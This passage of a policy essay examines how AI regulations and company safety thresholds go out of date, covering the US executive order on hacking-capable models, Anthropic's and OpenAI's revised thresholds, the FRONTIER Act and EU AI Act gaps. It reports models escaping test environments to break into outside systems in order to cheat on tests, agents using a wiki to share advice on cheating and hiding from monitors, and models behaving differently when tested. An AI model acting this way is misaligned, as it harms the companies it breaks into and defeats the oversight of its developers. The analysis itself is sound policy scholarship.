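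The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, until August 1 to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The law firm Skadden thinks the arrangement could still become the basis for stronger oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026).

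There are good reasons for such a narrow trigger. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and a developer had just shown that the danger was real. A trigger for several dangers would have needed more agencies and more argument about where to set each threshold.

But a model that could guide someone through making a virus would not be "covered" if it were mediocre at hacking. The order also leaves out most specialised biology models, for which Executive Order 14110 had a separate compute threshold, as well as models that might sabotage their developers' work and models that greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic tracks this last ability partly because faster research could bring all the other dangers sooner. The government has other policies on biological weapons, such as DNA screening, but they don't let officials examine a model early.

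The order also works only if developers come forward. A foreign company that plans to release its model's weights publicly has little reason to show them to the NSA first. Even a cooperative developer may already be using the model when the 30-day window opens. For Mythos, the window would have opened on March 8, after 12 days of internal use.

### How the companies changed their thresholds

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves to other computers and survive there. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. It said it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought this level of ability required its stronger safeguards.

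The same revision added a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic has struggled to define since. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one when it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the higher one when it could dramatically speed up AI progress. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced both with a single threshold, based on compressing two years of progress into one. In April it clarified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not in how much researchers get done.

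In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much compute in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. Two such years are worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so a model would have to help achieve that much in one year. Doubling researchers' output would probably achieve much less, because experiments also need computers and time.

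In July 2026 Anthropic changed the threshold again to deal with a harder case, in which AI tools keep progress at ninefold a year when it would otherwise have slowed to threefold. The tools make a large difference, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

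The timing of some changes looks suspicious. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its latest model had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the company removed the threshold. It had a reasonable defence, because its new sabotage threshold addressed much the same worry and, by its own account, already applied to several older models. But the new threshold only committed Anthropic to report on its models' abilities and how it monitored them, while the old one had required it to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

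When the Mythos system card came out, the higher biological weapons threshold in Anthropic's policy covered any model that could "significantly help" a well-supported team make a new weapon worse than covid. Anthropic admitted that, read literally, this already described Mythos and many other models, since they made almost any scientist more productive. It said it had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably rewrite the text. Seven weeks later, it changed the threshold to require that a model be able to replace one of a few hundred such experts.

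The new wording matches what Anthropic had been testing for, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a badly worded threshold or changing it so that a model won't cross it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself argued the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. The February rewrite weakened that incentive by dropping the implied promise to pause, which also made the thresholds matter less.

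OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The company graded each risk from low to critical and, as Fortune (2025) reports, said it would not release a model above "medium". In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company stopped testing for persuasion, where its recent models had already reached medium risk. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for users and model behaviour. It also began researching dangers for which it had set no formal thresholds, including models that copy themselves or hide what they can do.

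Google DeepMind and OpenAI moved in opposite directions on persuasion. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to the summary of Google DeepMind (2024). The company added deceptive models in February 2025 and harmful manipulation that September, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. Both companies had access to much the same research, so the difference probably reflects their judgement about which dangers belong in such a framework more than any new discovery about persuasion.

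On April 17, 2026, ten days after the Mythos announcement, Google DeepMind added an earlier warning stage to some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that a model can now trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant, before the risk reaches the level the company considers critical. The lower threshold reduces the harm from a badly placed critical threshold, because a model that falls just short of the critical one can still trigger an assessment and safeguards.

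### How tests age

The test for a threshold can stop working even if the threshold stays the same. Once models get nearly everything right, a test can't show whether a new one is slightly or vastly better. Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on whether scores were rising faster than before, which is a noisy measure, and on what its staff thought of the model. It concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the automated-research threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

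Trials that involve people can stay useful longer than automated tests. For the higher biological threshold, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to devise a catastrophic scenario with Mythos's help, and had experts judge the results. Every plan had critical flaws, including those from Mythos working as an agent, while experts consistently produced largely workable ones. The trial could therefore still measure further improvement. But on an automated test of designing and modelling biological sequences, Mythos nearly matched leading human experts, so that test will soon have little improvement left to measure.

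A test can also underestimate a model because of weak elicitation, which means failing to get the model's best work out of it. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If a model solves a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 59% for four attempts and 89% for ten. With a pass mark of 50%, the model fails if it gets one attempt and passes if it gets four. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked can keep trying until one does. Anthropic thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low, but new ways to get more out of a model keep appearing, and each can turn an old result into an underestimate.

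Models can also recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, which makes good results harder to trust.

Anthropic's early policy was meant to leave a margin for such errors. Developers would test a model early enough that its effective compute could grow sixfold before it reached a dangerous threshold. The company couldn't predict how much closer that increase would bring a model to the threshold, and dropped the figure in 2024. It also stopped naming tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. This keeps the tests current but makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to a result.

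Anthropic measures how much help a model gives against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2023. If it compared each model with the previous one, each improvement might look small, even if together the improvements turned a useless assistant into an expert.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill with Lori Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The bill has three tiers, and developers in a higher tier also have the duties of the lower ones:

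| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly outside audit |
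| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must happen in one of three ways. The model might give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might act without meaningful human oversight and carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user.

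This list is much wider than the June order's, but it excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Without the condition on the source, the release of one dangerous model would make the same help from every later model "publicly available" and therefore exempt.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

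Much of what happens to a developer under the bill therefore depends on capability, but the bill applies only above a compute threshold. DeepSeek's R1 would be exempt from every part of it, including the emergency orders. Officials would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking better training methods into account. Better methods are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the bill only lets officials raise it. This restriction protects small companies from a regulator who keeps expanding the rules, but it would also keep capable models below the threshold exempt unless Congress acts again.

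The bill deals better with outdated tests. Applicants for a verifier's licence would have to explain how their methods will keep up with changes in AI, and officials would have to revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete. However, the bill is aimed at state laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It would stop states from adding new duties in the same area, so California could not fill the gap if the federal rules went out of date.

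Congress had made little progress on such bills by the autumn. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Do capability triggers last longer?

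Capability triggers hold up better than compute thresholds as training becomes more efficient. If R1 matched the best models of its day, a test would have shown it, no matter how few operations DeepSeek used to train it. The same is true of small models distilled from larger ones. Tests can also account for tools and long answers, but only if testers use both.

Critics of compute thresholds tend to overlook their advantage in dealing with new kinds of danger. A threshold covers a large model whatever danger it turns out to pose, while a capability trigger covers only the dangers someone thought to list. Anthropic's list left out hacking six weeks before hacking became the company's reason for withholding a model. Adding a domain to such a list is easier than rewriting a law, but people have to notice the need, design a test and agree on a pass mark.

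Testing is also slow and expensive. Anthropic found in 2024 that running full tests every three months led its staff to favour frequency over thoroughness, so it extended the interval to six months. Even then, the human trials for Mythos took so long that the company ran them on an earlier version and used automated tests to argue that the final one was no more dangerous. A university or start-up could hardly afford such trials, which is the best reason to keep compute or spending as a first filter. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a similar approach for federal law, which would cover models because of their strong capabilities and use revenue and spending to identify the largest developers. The proposal lists offensive cyber operations among the main risks, although the company's own scaling policy still has no threshold for them.

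The objection about timing is harder to answer, because once there is a model to test, someone may already be using it or trying to steal it. Testing during training helps, as in METR's example, and so does an earlier warning stage like Google DeepMind's. Neither gives officials the months of notice that a planned training run does.

There are good reasons to keep the NSA's hacking test and its pass mark secret. If the NSA published the test, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers might learn from the tasks. A secret pass mark is also easy to update, since officials don't have to publish a proposal and wait for comments. But outsiders can't tell whether the pass mark is so high that no model reaches it, whether officials have moved it to suit a favoured company, or whether every new model already gets full marks. The order lets the government share its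 assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The government could also publish how many models it had tested and when it last changed the pass mark, which would let people check whether the trigger was still working without revealing how to pass the test.

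## Rules tied to intended purpose and market release

Product-safety laws usually start to apply when a company offers something for sale. A toy maker in the EU must make sure a toy is safe before selling it, but can test dangerous designs in the workshop. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it treated AI much the same way, as a finished product with a maker, a purpose and a date of sale.

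### A product with a purpose

The AI Act proposal's threat model was a badly designed product that harms people once others start using it, such as a hiring program that unfairly rejects women. The proposal used a system's intended purpose as a proxy for risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online guide to the law, explains that the proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks. A program for ranking job applicants was high-risk and one for recommending films was not, even if both worked the same way. Placing a system on the market or putting it into service triggered the rules.

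The Act still uses these terms and defines them broadly. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider places a system on the market by supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, including the provider's own use in the EU.

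This design has advantages. Regulators can use a system's purpose to work out what could go wrong and which tests to require, and its sale gives them a company to hold responsible and a date when the rules start to apply. The design also leaves experiments alone. But it works only if each system has a main use that its maker knows in advance, and if the system can't hurt outsiders before its maker releases it.

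### ChatGPT and the added chapter

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Act was still a draft. The model behind it had no single purpose. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* lists writing code, offering medical advice and generating images among the tasks people can adapt such models to do. A developer could call its model a general assistant and avoid nearly all the duties for high-risk systems. If the law instead counted every possible use as intended, nearly every such model would be high-risk.

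EU governments had begun discussing general-purpose AI in 2021, but ChatGPT made the problem urgent. The Council, which represents those governments, and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Act. The Act defines these models by their ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however the provider markets them. All providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by training compute, must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

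| Date | Event | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 |
| July 12, 2024 | The EU publishes the Act with the new chapter | 19 |
| August 2, 2025 | The chapter's duties begin to apply | 32 |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine providers | 44 |

If ChatGPT had come out two years later, lawmakers would probably have needed longer to respond, because they would have had to amend a law they had just passed.

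The added chapter took effect before most of the original rules. The rules for high-risk systems rely on technical standards, which the Commission requested from two European standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. The EU has postponed the rules for uses such as hiring to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

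The new chapter solved only part of the problem. It no longer relies on intended purpose to identify a dangerous model, but it still mostly relies on the model being on the market.

### Nudification tools

The Act's original list of banned practices didn't mention software that turns ordinary photographs of real people into fake nudes. One such app, DeepNude, appeared in 2019, two years before the Commission's proposal, so the omission was partly the drafters' choice and not only a result of later technology.

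General-purpose chatbots then made the problem much larger. Around the beginning of 2026, users of the social network X got xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. A ban limited to systems intended for making fake nudes would have covered DeepNude, whose maker advertised it for that single purpose, but probably not Grok, which was a general assistant.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, banned both kinds of system. It is dated July 8, and the ban has applied since December 2, 2026, about 11 months after the Grok scandal. Its introductory clauses cite the spread of nudification apps but don't name Grok, so the connection is an inference from the timing. Lawmakers could move quickly because the Commission had already proposed the bill in November 2025 to simplify and postpone other parts of the Act.

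A provider may not release a system intended to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system with other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. A single image that can't be reproduced would therefore not be enough. But the ban would cover a product marketed as a photo editor if anyone could repeatedly make it undress people and the company hadn't taken such measures.

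Providers' safeguards have to match the state of the art, so the standard for adequate safeguards should rise as methods improve. People who use a system to make such images also break the law, even if the system has a lawful purpose. The rule on adults' images covers only realistic depictions and allows those the person has explicitly consented to. A cartoon or a medical simulation can therefore remain legal.

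For this one harm, the EU stopped letting the provider's stated purpose decide whether a system is dangerous, but elsewhere in the same regulation it gave the provider's description more weight. AI in a machine now counts as a "safety component" because of a safety function only if the provider intended it to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety. This change spares harmless convenience features from the high-risk rules.

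The ban applies when someone releases the system, puts it into service or uses it for the banned purpose, not when a developer builds a model that can make these images. This timing is sensible for a nudification app, which hurts nobody while it sits unused in a laboratory, but an AI agent with network access could cause harm before its release.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did it to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions had described a simulation, but a configuration mistake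 had connected the models to the internet.

Meta and Google reported similar events. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google disclosed on September 18 that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems. Soares also reports that OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the AI Act about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

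Another case caused no obvious damage. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents spent about two months using a largely dormant programming wiki as a message board, where they exchanged advice on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding from human monitors. Outside researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident on September 5, after Reuters had reported it. Two days later, the Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI but did not say when.

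At the time of the Hugging Face break-in, Article 55 of the AI Act already imposed duties for models with systemic risk, including a duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. But Tech Policy Press notes that the Commission could not investigate or impose fines until August 2026, after the break-in.

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies two gaps. The Code has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways but causes no measurable harm, as happened on the wiki. The duties under Article 55 also begin only when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging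 Face break-in was for internal research only.

### The exemption for research and testing

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, 虎嗅网 points out, the acts would have been crimes. It is much less clear whether the AI Act covers what an unreleased model does during a test. The argument that it doesn't has four premises:

1. The Act covers a general-purpose model only once its provider has placed it on the market. For complete AI systems, putting them into service is enough, but the Act doesn't mention that trigger for models.
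2. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
3. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of any AI system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service.
4. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model, and OpenAI was testing it at the time.

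If all four are right, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to assess that model's risks or report what it did.

The main reply is that using a model in-house can count as placing it on the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety group Apollo Research, offers two ways to reach that conclusion. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to cover a company supplying a model to its own staff for business use. The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, since their examples include use in internal processes. Pistillo admits that it stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and removes most of the difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service.

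The more persuasive argument that the EU AI Act covers internal use starts from how companies use models. A model can do little on its own, so developers build it into a system that can run programs, read files and reach other computers. Under Recital 97, one of the Act's introductory clauses, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. Putting a system into service includes using it within the provider's own business in the EU. A coding agent that a company builds on its own model and gives to its staff in Paris would therefore be covered, even if nobody outside the company could buy it.

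This argument depends heavily on Recital 97. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but do not let them override the articles, as Pistillo notes about a different recital. Recital 97 also contains an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company would surely rely on this exception. The Commission could answer that a model that helps build the next product is essential to that product, but the company could reply that research tools are not part of what it sells.

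The Act also has a geographical limit. A model that only staff in San Francisco use may not have entered service in the EU, though Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if staff in Europe use the model's results.

Recital 97 also weakens the second premise, because it limits the exclusion to models whose "sole purpose" before release is research, development and prototyping. A model that writes a company's everyday software has other purposes too. This limit matters because a company can use a model for a long time before releasing it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before its release.

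The exemption for testing is harder to get around. In Pistillo's reading, it ends when a company starts using a system, whether in-house or publicly, but Pistillo accepts that testing before internal use is probably outside the Act. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A model that leaves a simulation by accident hardly fits that definition.

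Another exemption, in Article 2(6), covers AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. To work out what counts as scientific, Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale research under controlled conditions from research to develop products. By that standard, training a small model to study deception would be science, while making the training of commercial models more efficient would be product development. A model that broke into another company was not meaningfully under controlled conditions. But size is a doubtful test, as Pistillo acknowledges, because particle physics is plainly science and needs enormous machines.

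Even the fourth premise covers only part of the Hugging Face case, because Sol was OpenAI's flagship. The Commission told Soares that duties for the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle", from the start of the main pre-training run until retirement. The law firm Freshfields gives the same starting point. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model, before or after release, as part of the same lifecycle. OpenAI may therefore have had duties for Sol but not for the other model in the break-in.

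The Commission's position also creates a timing problem. If the duties cover a model's training only when the provider eventually releases the model, nobody can be certain during training whether the duties apply. A company whose model causes an accident in a test could cancel the release and argue that it never had to report anything. Cancelling might be the right decision, but outsiders would still need to know about the accident.

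Pistillo makes a strong case that if the Act covered in-house systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would regulate a company's weaker specialised tools and exempt its most capable models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house, and stresses models that help to build their successors. Such a model could be among the most important in the world even if it is never sold.

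On the wording alone, the Commission has a good case for models already on sale, a reasonable one for models used inside a company, and a weak one for unreleased models used only in tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus and attributes the difficulty to the Act's origins as product legislation.

The exemption made sense in 2021 because it protected research from paperwork, and a failed experiment with the AI of that time rarely harmed anyone outside the laboratory. If the drafters had known that a model under test could break into another company's systems, they would probably have exempted only tests that stayed contained. The exemption went out of date because capabilities changed. Developers weren't using it to evade the rules, since they would have tested unreleased models with or without it.

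### The Commission's questions

The Commission has told companies that it has the necessary powers. In September, after Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce its safeguards.

By late August the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests to the most advanced developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't escape. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the break-ins, but the Commission's AI Office reportedly found these insufficient and demanded more. It also wanted to know whether the models had reached any EU-based organisations.

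On October 9 the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models that escape control, how well people can monitor them, and AI that improves itself. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, and by December 6 it had not announced an investigation.

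According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The case would then focus on the company's precautions rather than the escaped model, but the company could still argue that the duty to assess risks didn't apply to that model or that test. If the Commission wins, it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

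The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, but this is a much weaker threat when the model was never for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could say it had shut the model down and switched to another. Pandit suggested that regulators might instead restrict models' internet access until the company fixes the safety problem. The AI Office would need staff to check compliance, and its evaluation unit had 36 in July. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office has enough legal power but needs more money, expertise and political support.

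### California's duty to report on internal use

California's SB 53 largely avoids the argument about release because it applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above its compute threshold. Large developers must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An Illinois law also lists development as one of its triggers, according to 虎嗅网, but the main disclosure duties in both states still begin at deployment.

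SB 53 defines harm much more narrowly. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, as in the FRONTIER Act. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The advice on the German wiki about hiding from monitors might be relevant here, though OpenAI could argue that cheating on tests did not increase the risk of a catastrophe.

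The two laws therefore leave different gaps:

| Event | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A model already on sale breaks into a company during a test and injures nobody | The developer probably has to report it | Usually no duty to report |
| An unreleased model does the same | Disputed | Usually no duty to report |
| Agents take over a website without measurable harm | No clear deadline | Usually no duty to report |
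| A large developer assesses whether an in-house model could cause a catastrophe | Disputed | The developer must send the state a summary |

The summaries of internal risk are also confidential, and the developer assesses the risk itself. California officials could learn of a dangerous model from them before its release, but only if the developer recognises the danger. SB 53 gives the state no power to stop the model's use.

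There is a good reason for the high bar for harm. If companies had to report every odd test result, officials would receive thousands of reports and might miss the important ones. But a break-in at another company is far more serious and shows that containment has failed. Officials would want to know that before a similar failure injures someone.

OpenAI said after the wiki incident that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended (Euronews, 2026). It promised to publish a framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these incidents. Johnston wants legislators to expand those laws, because a voluntary framework won't bind the next company whose model escapes.

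## How rules have been revised and which methods worked

Governments did eventually revise most of the rules described so far. They used agency rules, new statutes and, in the EU, an amendment to a law that had only partly taken effect. Four tests help to compare how well these revisions worked:

1. **Noticing.** How soon did officials learn that the rule had a gap?
2. **Speed.** How long was the revision lag, from the event that exposed the gap to the day the new rule took effect?
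3. **Fit.** Did the new rule match the new threat?
4. **Leftovers.** Did anyone clear away what the old rule had left behind, such as weak encryption built to comply with it?

The revision lag depends heavily on which event it is counted from. The EU's ban on nudification tools came 11 months after the Grok scandal, but about seven years after the DeepNude app of 2019. The table counts from the Grok scandal because the EU had no AI law to revise in 2019. The first chip limits, in October 2022, did not cover renting chips abroad, so the table counts that lag from their introduction.

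| Gap in the rule | Noticing | Revision lag | Fit | Leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit encryption keys too weak for commerce | 3 years after the limit | 4½ years (summer 1995 to January 2000) | Good | Weak keys stayed in software until 2015 |
| Clusters of ordinary computers | By May 1999 | 6 years 11 months (May 1999 to April 2006) | Poor: the new measure still rated single machines | BIS dropped the old measure |
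| AI chips with slowed connections | At once | About 1 year (to October 2023) | Partial: the H20 exploited the condition BIS dropped | Chips already sold stayed in use |
| Fast memory on the H20 | By December 2024 | More than 1 year (to April 2025) | Good, but officials reversed course after three months | Chips already sold stayed in use |
| Chips rented abroad | By January 2024 | 4 years 1 month (October 2022 to November 2026) | Fairly good: small separate sites may escape | BIS repealed most of an unenforced 2025 rule |
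| Laboratory insiders with select agents | 7 years after the anthrax letters | About 4 years (2008 to October 2012) | Good | None |
| SARS virus missing from the list | At once | About 9 years (2003 to October 2012) | Good | None |
| General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act | Before ChatGPT | 2 years 8 months (November 2022 to August 2025) | Partial: duties still depend on market release | Older models have until August 2027 |
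| Nudification by general chatbots | By 2019 | 11 months (to December 2026) | Good for released products | Too early to tell |

Five of the nine lags lasted about four years or longer, and few of them occurred because people were slow to notice the problem. For example, the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024, nearly three years before it restricted chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies. The laboratory insider case is the clearest exception, because the FBI took seven years to reach its conclusion.

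The two shortest lags were for the BIS chip rule and the nudification ban. BIS could rewrite its rule by itself. The ban needed the European Parliament and the Council, but they already had an AI bill in front of them. The three longest lags, for the SARS virus, computer clusters and encryption keys, all involved rules that officials could change without a new statute.

The table includes only gaps that prompted a revision, so it makes revision look better than it is. The EU's compute threshold has no final lag because the Commission has never changed it.

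### The EU threshold that has not moved

Legally, the threshold creates only a presumption, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that in practice it will often determine what the rule covers, because it gives companies and officials a clear cutoff.

Lawmakers expected the compute threshold to become outdated. Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change certain parts of an EU law without a new law. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if they ask for more time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that favours compute thresholds, presents this power as an answer to the problem that new training methods soon make any fixed number outdated.

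The Commission decides for itself when a change is necessary. Its *General FAQ* says it "must" make changes when necessary, while another European Commission page uses "may". The second page says the Commission could change the existing threshold or add others so that the rule continues to single out the most advanced models.

In a document dated January 20, 2025, the French government urged the Commission to update the threshold before the duties began to apply on August 2, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). DeepSeek released R1 the same day. R1 was evidence that the threshold was too high to catch every leading model, but by July France and Germany were pushing to raise it and ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*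 (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold, along with giving companies a way to rebut the presumption.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the Commission to speed up the delegated act and raise the threshold to 10²⁶, ideally before August 2025. It also asked the Commission to stop counting compute used to generate synthetic data. Together, these changes would have exempted many models and understated the compute used for the rest.

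The Commission planned to brief EU governments on an update in September 2025. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), the press reported in February 2026 on an internal document that scheduled a delegated act "tentatively" for that year. The same document postponed further work on the qualitative criteria for systemic risk. The Commission uses such criteria to designate dangerous models below the threshold, so they could deal with a model like R1.

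Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to a change, even though observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Enforcement began in August with the old threshold, which was still in force in early December 2026, more than 22 months after the French request.

The Commission has moved faster with non-binding instruments. It consulted the public on guidelines for general-purpose models from April 22 to May 22, 2025, and published them that July. The guidelines set two compute thresholds of their own. A model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third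 of the compute used to train the original.

These figures can also go out of date, and the second, the one-third threshold, may already have. Reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training but greatly improved the model's mathematics. A company that improved another developer's model that much, with the same share of compute, would normally stay below the threshold. The Commission can correct its guidelines without asking Parliament or the Council, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

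Leaving the threshold alone has harmed companies less than lobbyists have suggested. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can already contest the presumption of systemic risk, and its extra duties end if the Commission agrees. But the provider has to prepare the case and meet those duties until it gets an answer, and officials have to read each submission. Nobody has a similar reason to report a dangerous model below the threshold.

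### Yearly advice in California

California came close to giving a state official the power to change its threshold. Senator Scott Wiener's first bill on advanced AI, SB 1047, would have created a Board of Frontier Models that could update which models the law covered, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, originally let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

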